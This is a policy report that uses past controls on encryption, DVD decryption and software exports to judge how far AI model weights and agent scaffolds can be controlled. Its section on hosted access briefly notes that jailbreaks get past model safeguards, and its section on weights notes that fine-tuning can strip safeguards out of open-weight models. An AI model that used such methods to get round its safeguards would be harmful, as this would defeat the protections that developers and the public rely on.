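# Controlling software distribution: what past attempts by governments and firms imply for AI model weights and agent scaffolds

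## What it means to control software distribution, and how to tell whether it worked

Controlling software distribution means deciding who may obtain, run or pass on a program. Governments do this through export licences, criminal law and court orders. Firms do it through copyright claims, copy protection and app-store rules, or by keeping a program on their own machines and letting customers use it over the internet. Governments and firms have tried to restrict encryption, tools for decrypting DVDs, pirated works, malware and phone apps. By 2019 they were also trying to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they have since extended these efforts to the programs that run those models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

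A government that wants to keep a powerful AI model from a rival state has to hold back a file, and so does a developer who wants to keep one from criminals. US officials had much the same practical problem when they required licences to export encryption software.

### Why software is hard to hold back

Anyone who has a program can make identical copies at almost no cost, and so can anyone they give a copy to. Unlike a smuggler who sells a machine tool, someone who sends a file still has it. A control on copies therefore has to stop every holder from sharing, because someone who wants the software needs only one willing holder. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, adds that developers cannot revoke software they have shared if they change their minds, which matters because the effects of a new technology are hard to forecast.

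The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, according to *Background*, a chapter of a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). BitTorrent is a file-sharing protocol in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. It doesn't need a central server to hold the file, so nobody can stop the sharing by shutting one down.

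Withholding part of the software gives only limited control over who uses it. The Microsoft researchers who built DialoGPT, a chatbot, worried that its output was often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could find substitutes for that code online, so the method screened people by their effort, which is a poor guide to their intent. Shevlane allows that people willing to go to this trouble may be more responsible on average, but calls the method imprecise and insecure.

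Anyone who wants to control software looks for a control point, which is a person, firm or machine that distribution or use must pass through and that somebody can force to block it. Before the first release, the obvious control point is the developer. NTIA notes that restrictions work best on AI models that have not yet spread, but that evidence of danger may appear only after release. Anyone who acts before a model spreads may therefore have to act without that evidence.

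After release, software can still be controlled at several other points. Hosts such as GitHub (for code) and Hugging Face (for AI models) store files for the public, and a copyright holder can send them a takedown notice, a formal demand to remove material. Anyone who kept a copy can respond by putting up a mirror, which is another copy at a different address. App stores can refuse a program, and device makers can also block sideloading, which is installing an app from somewhere other than the maker's own store. Many programs are useless without a server that checks a licence, supplies updates or does the computing, and the server's owner can switch it off. Courts can punish people who distribute a program if someone can identify them and they live within the court's reach. Large AI models can also be controlled through the hardware they run on. NTIA observes that big or heavily used models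 are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and the owners of those centres can receive legal orders.

Copies that survive all this may still reach few people. GitHub argued in its comments to NTIA that content on the public internet is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when platforms help people find and share it. GitHub had an interest in saying so, since it is a host and was arguing against government restrictions. But the claim can be tested, and it is the main reason to count users as well as copies.

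### Source code, finished programs and hosted access

How much control survives a release depends on what the recipient actually gets.

Source code is the text that programmers write. Anyone who has it can read how the program works, change it and build a new version. Programmers often do this by making a fork, a copy of a project that they develop separately. A finished program is the version a computer runs, which software tools produce by translating the source code into machine instructions (export regulators call this object code). It is as easy to copy as source code but much harder to read or alter, although Shevlane warns that a well-motivated attacker may still recover what is inside. The developer can require a licence key that expires, but cannot watch how people use the program on their own computers.

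With hosted access, the program runs on the provider's machines, and users send requests and receive results without ever holding a copy. Shevlane argues for this arrangement because it lets a developer offer software as a tool people can use without handing it over as information they can inspect and copy. The provider can check users' identities, cap their requests, monitor their activity, cut off those who break the rules, and withdraw a feature that turns out to be harmful. Once users have a local copy, most of these powers disappear and the rest become weak.

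Hosting also gives incomplete control. NTIA points out that users of closed AI models get past safeguards with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks. A customer can also train another model on a hosted model's outputs. This is called distillation, and it reproduces some of the original's abilities without copying the original. Quotas on requests slow it down. Hosting also depends on nobody stealing the model file from the provider's servers.

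### Where model weights and agent scaffolds fall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and usually sell hosted access to the model.

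Weights resemble a finished program in that people can copy and run them but cannot read them as a programmer reads source code. They are closer to source code in that people can modify them cheaply, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. According to NTIA, such changes typically take far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and hostile users can strip out a model's safeguards this way and then distribute the altered version. Safeguards that exist only inside the weights therefore do little against someone who holds the weights. The main remaining obstacle is hardware, which is a serious obstacle only for large models.

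An agent scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In a typical design, the scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

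A scaffold is source code or a finished program. It needs no special hardware, and a capable programmer who knows roughly what it does can write a replacement. Unlike most software, though, it does nothing useful without a model. Shevlane describes a similar, earlier case, in which outside developers built applications around GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI hosted. The code of a mathematics chatbot could place each user's question in a template of sample answers, including one that declined a question about politics. OpenAI could monitor the incoming text, so it could in principle notice if the developer turned the chatbot into something broader than promised. Similarly, if an agent scaffold calls a hosted model, the model's provider can refuse to serve it, no matter how many people have the scaffold's code. If the scaffold calls an open-weight model on the user's own machine, no provider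 can block it in this way.

### What an export control is

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before someone sends a listed item abroad or releases it to a foreign person. According to Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), governments keep lists of military and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses), with technical specifications for each entry. They can also use "catch-all controls" to require a licence for an unlisted item because of its destination or intended use, such as in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Both kinds of control cover software and "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An AI model might count as either software or technology, and Brockmann reports that many states are unclear about how the rules apply. Enforcement is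 also difficult. No physical goods cross a border, so the authorities depend on audits and digital forensics to detect and prove a violation.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), sending an item out of the country in any manner is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, showing someone source code can count as releasing it, as when an engineer in California shows controlled code on a screen to a colleague with a foreign passport and a work visa. The rule doesn't cover object code, so giving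 the same colleague the compiled program is not a deemed export. It also doesn't cover releases to lawful permanent residents of the United States or people with certain protected statuses, as University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains.

The regulations have a large exemption for published software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, they generally don't cover software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance by posting it on an open website. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* applies this to the open-source code of its own projects, and an openly published agent scaffold would ordinarily qualify likewise. Oddly, a private transfer to one foreign customer may need a licence while a release to the whole world does not. The exemption is a policy choice, and BIS still controls some published encryption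 software and files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer or similar machine.

Hosted access has mostly fallen outside the rules as well. According to DeButts (2014), a BIS advisory opinion (BIS, 2014) found that letting customers use an application on a server without downloading it exports no software and so needs no licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes how a rule of November 2026 narrows that position. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop foreign companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Hosted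 models came under an export order only once, in June 2026, when Anthropic took two of its models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions at the end of that month (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Model weights had their own entry on the US control list for less than two years. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export covered weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies from a favoured group of countries could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards.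 Open-weight models were exempt. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies that helping certain foreign customers train covered models carried a substantial risk that the weights would be exported without a licence, "due to their digital nature". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule deleted the entry for weights.

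### Four measures of success

A control can change what millions of people do even if a few experts get round it, so people are often too quick to call it a failure after the first workaround. This report uses four measures to distinguish a control's different effects.

One measure of success is whether the control stopped determined users, the people with the skill and motive to seek out software that is banned or hard to get. The control fails by this measure if such a person could still get a working copy or an equivalent with a few days of effort, so a single reliable mirror is enough to defeat it.

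Another test is whether use fell among ordinary users, who take what is built in, offered by default or easy to install. Surveys, installation counts and network traffic can show this, but a fall after a ban may have another cause, such as a cheaper legal alternative that arrived in the same year. Better evidence comes from comparing people subject to the control with similar people who were not.

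The third measure is delay, meaning how much later the software spread than it would have without the control. Delay is the hardest to estimate because nobody observes when the software would otherwise have spread. It is most useful when somebody uses the time, for example to repair the flaws that a hacking tool exploits. OpenAI gained some time with GPT-2, an early language model, by releasing the smaller versions first. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or even years, which gives some idea of how long a useful delay has to be.

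The last measure is how much the control burdened lawful users. They may lose features, wait for licences or lose access altogether. NTIA notes that hospitals and banks value models they can run themselves because their data stays with them, and a control that permits only hosted access removes that benefit. Shevlane also considers the objection that hosting concentrates power in the developer, who may have a commercial interest in decisions about access. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that if everyone has a copy, nobody has a say in how others use theirs. That seems right, but it helps lawful users only where such oversight exists.

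An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A program called Dimmer cuts advertisements out of streamed video and also removes flashing images. It has two million users in one country, of whom 20,000 are enthusiasts who follow its development. The rest installed it from an app store because a friend suggested it. Broadcasters win a court order requiring app stores to remove Dimmer, and the enthusiasts post copies on other sites the same evening. But the streaming services change their video format every month, so Dimmer needs constant updates, which most users had been getting from the store without thinking about it.

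| Group | Users before the order | Users a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determined users | 20,000 | 19,500 |
| Ordinary users | 1,980,000 | 198,000 |
| Everyone | 2,000,000 | 217,500 |

The order stopped only 2.5% of determined users, but it cut use among ordinary users by 90%. It barely delayed enthusiasts, since each new version reaches the mirrors on the day of its release. It also harmed lawful users with photosensitive epilepsy, who had relied on Dimmer to remove flashing images.

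How well the control worked depends on the kind of harm the broadcasters wanted to prevent. They lose money roughly in proportion to the number of people who skip advertisements, so an 89% fall in total use is nearly a complete success. If Dimmer had instead opened the electronic locks on hospital medicine cabinets, the only figure in the table that mattered would be the 19,500 users who kept it, because any one of them could have done serious damage.

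## United States export controls on encryption

For about fifty years after the Second World War, the US government used export licences to slow the spread of encryption. Encryption makes a message unreadable without the key, a number that the sender and receiver keep secret. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages. A State Department official argued that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets keep information from the US government, according to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on a challenge to the controls.

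Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, judge US export policy on encryption a success for forty of its fifty years, largely because of its effect on ordinary software, including software sold inside the United States. People usually remember the policy as a failure, and strong encryption did spread despite it. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which is used to secure web connections. Both authors worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the policy's success.

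### Encryption as a munition

After World War II, governments were almost the only buyers of encryption equipment. The State Department classed all of it as munitions, whatever its purpose, largely on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications.

Every export of a munition needed its own licence, naming the product and the customer. Diffie and Landau explain why this worked badly for commerce. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a company allowed for buying even a major computer system. Manufacturers also sold through resellers, who might not know the final buyer or want to reveal one. And officials could refuse a sale even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product abroad, whereas the Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods, took foreign supply into account.

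Civilian researchers began working on cryptography in the 1970s. IBM developed a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing such research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment. Nobody seriously tried to get Congress to regulate the domestic use of encryption either. That left the government with export controls, which it used to influence what companies built.

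### What key length means

Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by key length. A 40-bit key is one of 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible numbers. If a cipher has no weakness, an attacker has to try keys one after another until one works. A computer that tests a million keys a second needs about 13 days to try all the 40-bit keys, and on average finds the right one in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying all the keys of 56 bits, the length that DES uses, takes 65,536 times as long, or about 2,300 years on the same computer.

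Attackers could buy much faster equipment. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated the cost of breaking each kind of key with the technology of late 1995. A $200 programmable chip could test 30 million keys a second. Custom chips were faster still, but only a buyer with a large budget could have them designed. The table gives their estimates of the average time to find one key.

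| Attacker's equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 of programmable chips | 12 minutes | 18 months |
| $300,000 of programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years. They also pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key.

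### From the 40-bit deal to the rule of January 2000

Industry won its first concession in 1992, when the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick approval for products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. Diffie and Landau point out that the deal still carried a risk for the NSA. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording, and it must decrypt an encrypted message before it can check the contents. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, sorting it would have become much harder.

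In early 1993 the government tried a different approach with a system called Clipper, which offered an 80-bit cipher to replace DES. Federal agencies would hold the keys, split into parts, and could combine the parts to read a message. The government adopted Clipper as an official standard in 1994, but few people bought it. Export law let officials block strong encryption products, but it did not let them make customers choose a product whose messages the government could read.

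By 1995 the 40-bit limit looked weak even to people outside the field. Two French graduate students broke the encryption in the export version of Netscape's web browser, which used a 40-bit key. They searched for the key during the idle time of computers at the École Polytechnique in Paris, which took a few days and cost them nothing.

A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the policy in 1996. Many of its sixteen members had served in government, and thirteen received security clearances for the work. The panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended making products with DES easy to export. The Clinton administration instead let manufacturers export DES products fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for arrangements that would let the authorities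 obtain keys.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton also moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS, so it was no longer legally a munition. The licensing staff moved with it. Encryption still faced stricter controls than other civilian goods because the new rules left out several exemptions that applied to other software, including one for software already available from foreign sources.

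The key-recovery plan lasted less than two years. In September 1998 the administration allowed freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys. American officials also tried to persuade other countries to adopt similar controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinated export controls and later added intrusion software to their list. In 1998 the members agreed to leave mass-market encryption of up to 64 bits uncontrolled, which implied that they would control anything stronger, but each state could still make its own decisions. In 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, and European governments became more interested in protecting their own traffic than in helping the United States restrict encryption.

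Congress was also considering a bill to loosen the controls. It passed five House committees in 1999 and was heading for a vote when Vice President Al Gore announced, on 16 September, that the administration would change the rules itself. The new rule took effect on 14 January 2000 and largely ended restrictions based on key length. Companies could export "retail" products, those sold widely and in volume with little customisation, after a single review. They could ship if the government had not replied within 30 days.

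Some controls remained. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists among the policy's aims keeping the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". The rule also excluded products for protecting large communications networks from the retail category. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, since national communications systems are the main target of American interception. By July 2000, after the European Union had removed controls among its members and close partners, the United States had stopped requiring licences for exports to the same countries.

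### PGP, the scannable book and foreign competitors

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote the email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in the early 1990s. PGP used much longer keys than the export rules allowed, and it spread over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation.

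During that period MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy for scanners to read. Anyone abroad could scan the pages, correct the errors and compile a working program. The government did not go to court over the book. Diffie and Landau suspect that it helped end the investigation, since a prosecutor would have had to explain why Zimmermann could not put online what a university press could sell in a shop. That is plausible, but the grand jury gave no reasons.

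The Commerce Department's 1996 rules required a licence to export encryption source code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM, but not to export the same code on paper. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The usual exemption for published software did not cover encryption. Putting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the owner took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

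Compliance was low among people who shared source code freely. The licensing system was designed for products made and sold by an identifiable company, not for loose groups of programmers in several countries. If Americans released an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers who had its source code could add it themselves. Regulators largely accepted this in the rule of January 2000, which let authors post encryption source code online without a licence as long as they notified the government when they did so.

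Foreign companies also sold encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, and found foreign firms whose advertisements warned of American red tape and weak encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study. The number of products on sale is weak evidence of how many people used them.

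### Bernstein and Junger: source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that officials required export licences for encryption but not for one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. He wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages that could turn such a function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd.

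The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the program, the academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995. The department then dropped the requirement for the paper, but kept it for the instructions and the program.

A federal district court ruled in Bernstein's favour several times, and in May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. Officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences. They were supposed to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, but there was no deadline after a referral. Rejected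 applicants could not ask a court to review the decision.

The government argued that source code differs from other writing because it can direct a computer. The majority replied that expressive code is protected even if it also has a practical function. Judge T.G. Nelson disagreed, observing that most people who obtain encryption code want to protect their messages, not discuss the code. His description fits most users, but the majority was concerned with the few who published code to explain their work. The majority also stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

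On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, which therefore no longer stands as precedent (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

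Bernstein then challenged the new rules. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, 2003). The judge dismissed the case in 2003. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reports that Bernstein could return to court if there was a serious threat of enforcement, and that his lawyers accused the government of repeatedly changing the rules to derail the suit.

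Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic version would need one if it contained controlled code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges added that national security can outweigh that protection, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. They sent the case back for a decision under the new regulations.

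Two appeals courts treated source code as protected expression, but one withdrew its opinion and the other left open whether the government could still require a licence. People often cite these cases as proof that the courts struck down the controls because code is speech, which overstates the rulings. The lawsuits put pressure on officials, who loosened the rules before either question reached the Supreme Court.

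### Did the controls fail?

The controls failed to stop determined users, probably even before PGP existed. Foreign firms had long made encryption equipment, and the US military had licensed its Second World War field cipher from a Swedish company. Once DES was a public standard, competent programmers abroad could write their own versions. By the 1990s people with an internet connection could get PGP, and by 1999 companies could choose from many strong foreign products. The NSA's most important targets were foreign governments, but outsiders cannot tell how many of them settled for weaker equipment.

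For ordinary users, the evidence suggests the opposite. Many people in the United States ended up with encryption weak enough to export, although no law limited what they could use at home. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. It could have built a stronger version for Americans, but developing two versions cost more, particularly if they had to work together. Selling a stronger version at home would also have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Few Americans demanded better security, so companies had little reason to bear the expense.

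Dorothy Denning's *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* describes the same incentives. Manufacturers wanted to build at the lowest cost and sell as widely as possible, and customers would pay only for as much encryption as they thought they needed. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, found that the controls may have discouraged American firms from improving security in general-purpose software, but that American software still dominated world markets. These findings carry some weight because they came from two agencies that ran the controls.

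The two-versions argument describes a strong tendency among manufacturers, but some companies did make stronger products for the home market. A government advisory group reported in 1998 that the German firm Brokat had entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. This suggests that the limit applied to the exported browsers and that buyers in the United States could get stronger encryption.

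It is harder to tell how much of the low use of encryption the controls caused. Diffie and Landau write that the share of the world's communications with any encryption was still tiny at the start of the 21st century, after the rules had loosened. They blame this partly on the difficulty of adding encryption to existing systems, and partly on weak incentives, since a company must pay up front for a feature that does little until almost everyone has it. And for much of the forty years that they count as a success, few people owned a computer that could encrypt anything, so there was little demand for the controls to suppress.

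The best evidence that the controls weakened ordinary software comes from the 1990s, when Diffie and Landau think the policy broke down. Netscape was shipping a browser with 40-bit encryption while people who cared about privacy were already using PGP. So the controls seem to have affected ordinary users most at about the time their failure against determined users became obvious.

The delay is hard to measure for the same reason. The controls held back strong encryption in mass-market products for at most about 23 years, the time between the adoption of DES and the rule of January 2000, and probably for much less. Even a few years would have been valuable to the NSA, which could keep reading messages in the meantime.

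The export controls harmed lawful users in several ways. Shoppers sent credit card numbers with weak protection or none, researchers held back their work for fear of prosecution, and American companies lost sales. Brokat hardly existed in 1994, yet by 1998 it held half of the European market for internet banking software, according to the same advisory group. The National Research Council reported that vendors felt at the mercy of the officials who decided on their licences, which gave them a reason to keep quiet about the harm.

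### Export-grade keys in 2015

One harm from the controls came to light only 15 years after they had mostly ended. Netscape developed SSL, the system that secures connections between browsers and websites, in the mid-1990s. SSL let a browser and a server select any encryption method that both supported, including deliberately weak ones, labelled "export", for products that American firms sold abroad. This let a server with strong encryption connect to a browser with weak encryption. SSL's successor, TLS, kept the same options.

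The export options limited certain public keys to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above because attackers have faster methods than trying every possibility. The usual attack on RSA, then the most common public-key system, is to factor a large number into its two primes, and researchers first did this for a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. After the rules loosened in 2000, the next version of TLS dropped the export options, but many programs and servers kept the old code to stay compatible with old software.

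In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this leftover code. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe how it works:

1. A browser asks a website for a normal, strong RSA connection.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network changes the request so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
3. The server still supports the export option, so it sends back a 512-bit key.
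4. The browser should reject this key, since it never asked for one, but a bug makes it accept the key.
5. The attacker factors the key, and can then read the traffic and impersonate the website.

Factoring a key took a few hours on rented computers and, according to Threatpost, cost about $100. Many servers reused the same weak key for days, so an attacker could break it and then intercept visitors' traffic. The bug affected most major browsers, including Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer.

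Internet scans showed that many servers still offered export encryption in 2015. Experts had assumed that almost none did, according to Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015). Censys' *The FREAK Attack* reports that on 3 March 2015, 26.3% of all servers offering secure web connections were vulnerable, as were 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trusted and 9.6% of the million most visited domains. Administrators acted quickly once the flaw was public, and the figure for servers with trusted certificates fell to 6.5%.

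Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Logjam targets Diffie-Hellman, a method that uses a large prime number to let two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. The export options limited that prime to 512 bits, and many servers used the same few primes. An attacker could do the hardest part of the calculation once for each prime and then break individual connections quickly. The researchers did this for the most common prime, which let them attack connections to 80% of the servers that still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. FREAK depended on a bug in the browser, but Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself, so a browser that followed the standard could still be vulnerable.

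Nadia Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, report that 8% of popular sites were vulnerable to Logjam. They also list a third attack on export-grade encryption, DROWN, which researchers announced in March 2016 and which affected 25% of popular sites.

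## DeCSS and the attempt to suppress DVD decryption software

Film studios began selling movies on DVD in 1997, scrambled with a 40-bit key, the length that American export rules had made common. In October 1999 DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling, appeared on a Norwegian teenager's website. The studios sued in New York to stop people from passing it on, and the body that licensed the scrambling system sued in California. The studios won their case, but anyone who wanted the program could still find it. The industry had much more success against companies that tried to sell the public ways to copy DVDs.

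### How the scrambling worked

Anyone can copy a digital film without losing quality, so the studios did not release films on DVD until they had some protection against piracy. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which Matsushita and Toshiba had presented to them.

A DVD player needed several keys to show a film. Each licensed manufacturer received a secret player key and built it into its machines. That key decrypted a disc key stored on the DVD, and the disc key decrypted a third key, which unscrambled the film's picture and sound. Every player had to work with every disc, so anyone who extracted one player key and worked out the procedure could decrypt the studios' whole DVD catalogue.

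Hundreds of manufacturers signed the licences, which were cheap. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes* (2000), manufacturers paid no royalties, only a fee of about $9,200 for each category of product. They had to keep the keys secret and could not build players with a digital output that people could use for copying.

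These promises may have mattered more than the scrambling. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals conceded that the trial had left it largely unclear how CSS prevented copying, as opposed to preventing playback on an unlicensed machine. Defence experts had testified that an exact copy of a scrambled disc would play normally. CSS did ensure that anyone who wanted to sell a DVD player had to sign a contract first, which made the manufacturers a control point.

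It also put a key in every player sold, and by mid-2000 more than five million American households owned a player. A key inside a chip is fairly hard to extract, but a software player has to load its key into the memory of an ordinary computer, where a skilled owner can look for it.

### How DeCSS appeared

Linux, a free operating system popular with programmers, had no licensed DVD player, and some of its users had organised a forum to work out how to bypass CSS. In July 1999 people on the technology site Slashdot were already discussing code that somebody had obtained by reverse-engineering a software player. One of them advised the others to download it and spread it as widely as possible, because it might turn out to be illegal.

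Jon Johansen, then fifteen, and two people he knew only by pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed player that September and recovered the procedure and keys. DeCSS went online on 6 October as a finished program, and its source code followed about three weeks later, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). Both versions contained the key of Xing Technology, whose software player had protected it poorly. Johansen testified that he wanted to play DVDs on Linux. But DeCSS ran on Windows, and the New York trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, didn't believe that Linux was his only reason.

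CSS used short, 40-bit keys, and that autumn a programmer named Frank Stevenson published an analysis showing that its design made them much weaker than their length implied. A home computer could work out a disc's key in well under a minute without any player key. The studios could have made future discs that Xing's key could not unlock, but after Stevenson's analysis this would not have stopped people from decrypting them.

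### Two lawsuits about a program already in circulation

Lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters to websites and internet providers between 4 and 23 November 1999, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December the industry had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries, about 93 of which were still up.

The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which by then issued the CSS licences, sued in California on 27 December. It sought an emergency order against 72 defendants but could name only 21 and identified the rest by web address, according to the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*. Protesters handed out diskettes at the courthouse and wore T-shirts with part of the code on the back. Others held contests for the best way to distribute the code.

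Eight studios sued in New York in January 2000, mainly targeting Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600* and had put DeCSS on its website. The studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The act separately bans offering the public a tool designed mainly for that purpose, even if nobody ever uses the tool to infringe copyright.

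Corley's lawyers argued that a cipher as weak as CSS did not "effectively" control access, as the statute required. Kaplan answered that this reading would protect only access controls that nobody could break, which need no protection. It also did not matter whether DeCSS's developers had wanted a Linux player, because the statute banned offering the program regardless of motive. The law has an exception for people who reverse-engineer software to make programs work together, but it did not cover Corley, who had copied DeCSS from someone else's site.

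After a preliminary order in January, Corley removed the program and published links to other sites that had it, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". By July the list had grown to nearly five hundred sites. In August Kaplan banned the links too, but only where the person linking knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and meant to spread it. He thought the ban would matter mainly for foreign sites, which the studios could not easily sue.

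Corley also argued that an order would be pointless because DeCSS was already widely available on the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him. Earlier in the opinion he had compared the program to a contagious disease. Closing a poisoned well ends an outbreak that comes from it, he reasoned, but finding the source "accomplishes nothing" once people infect one another. He issued the order anyway, comparing Corley to someone who sets fire to a pasture and points out that a wildfire is already on its way. If defendants could escape an order because others were doing the same thing, he reasoned, every defendant would have an incentive to recruit others. Corley's site was also busy, so each day it might supply the program to somebody who did not yet have it.

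That last point is the strongest. People determined to get DeCSS had hundreds of other places to look, so an order against one popular site could affect only ordinary users who would not have looked further.

The Second Circuit upheld both bans in November 2001. It agreed with the courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* that computer code can be speech, but held that the government may regulate what a program does when somebody runs it. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan engraved on it. They accepted that the choice was between restricting some communication and tolerating some decryption, and left it to Congress.

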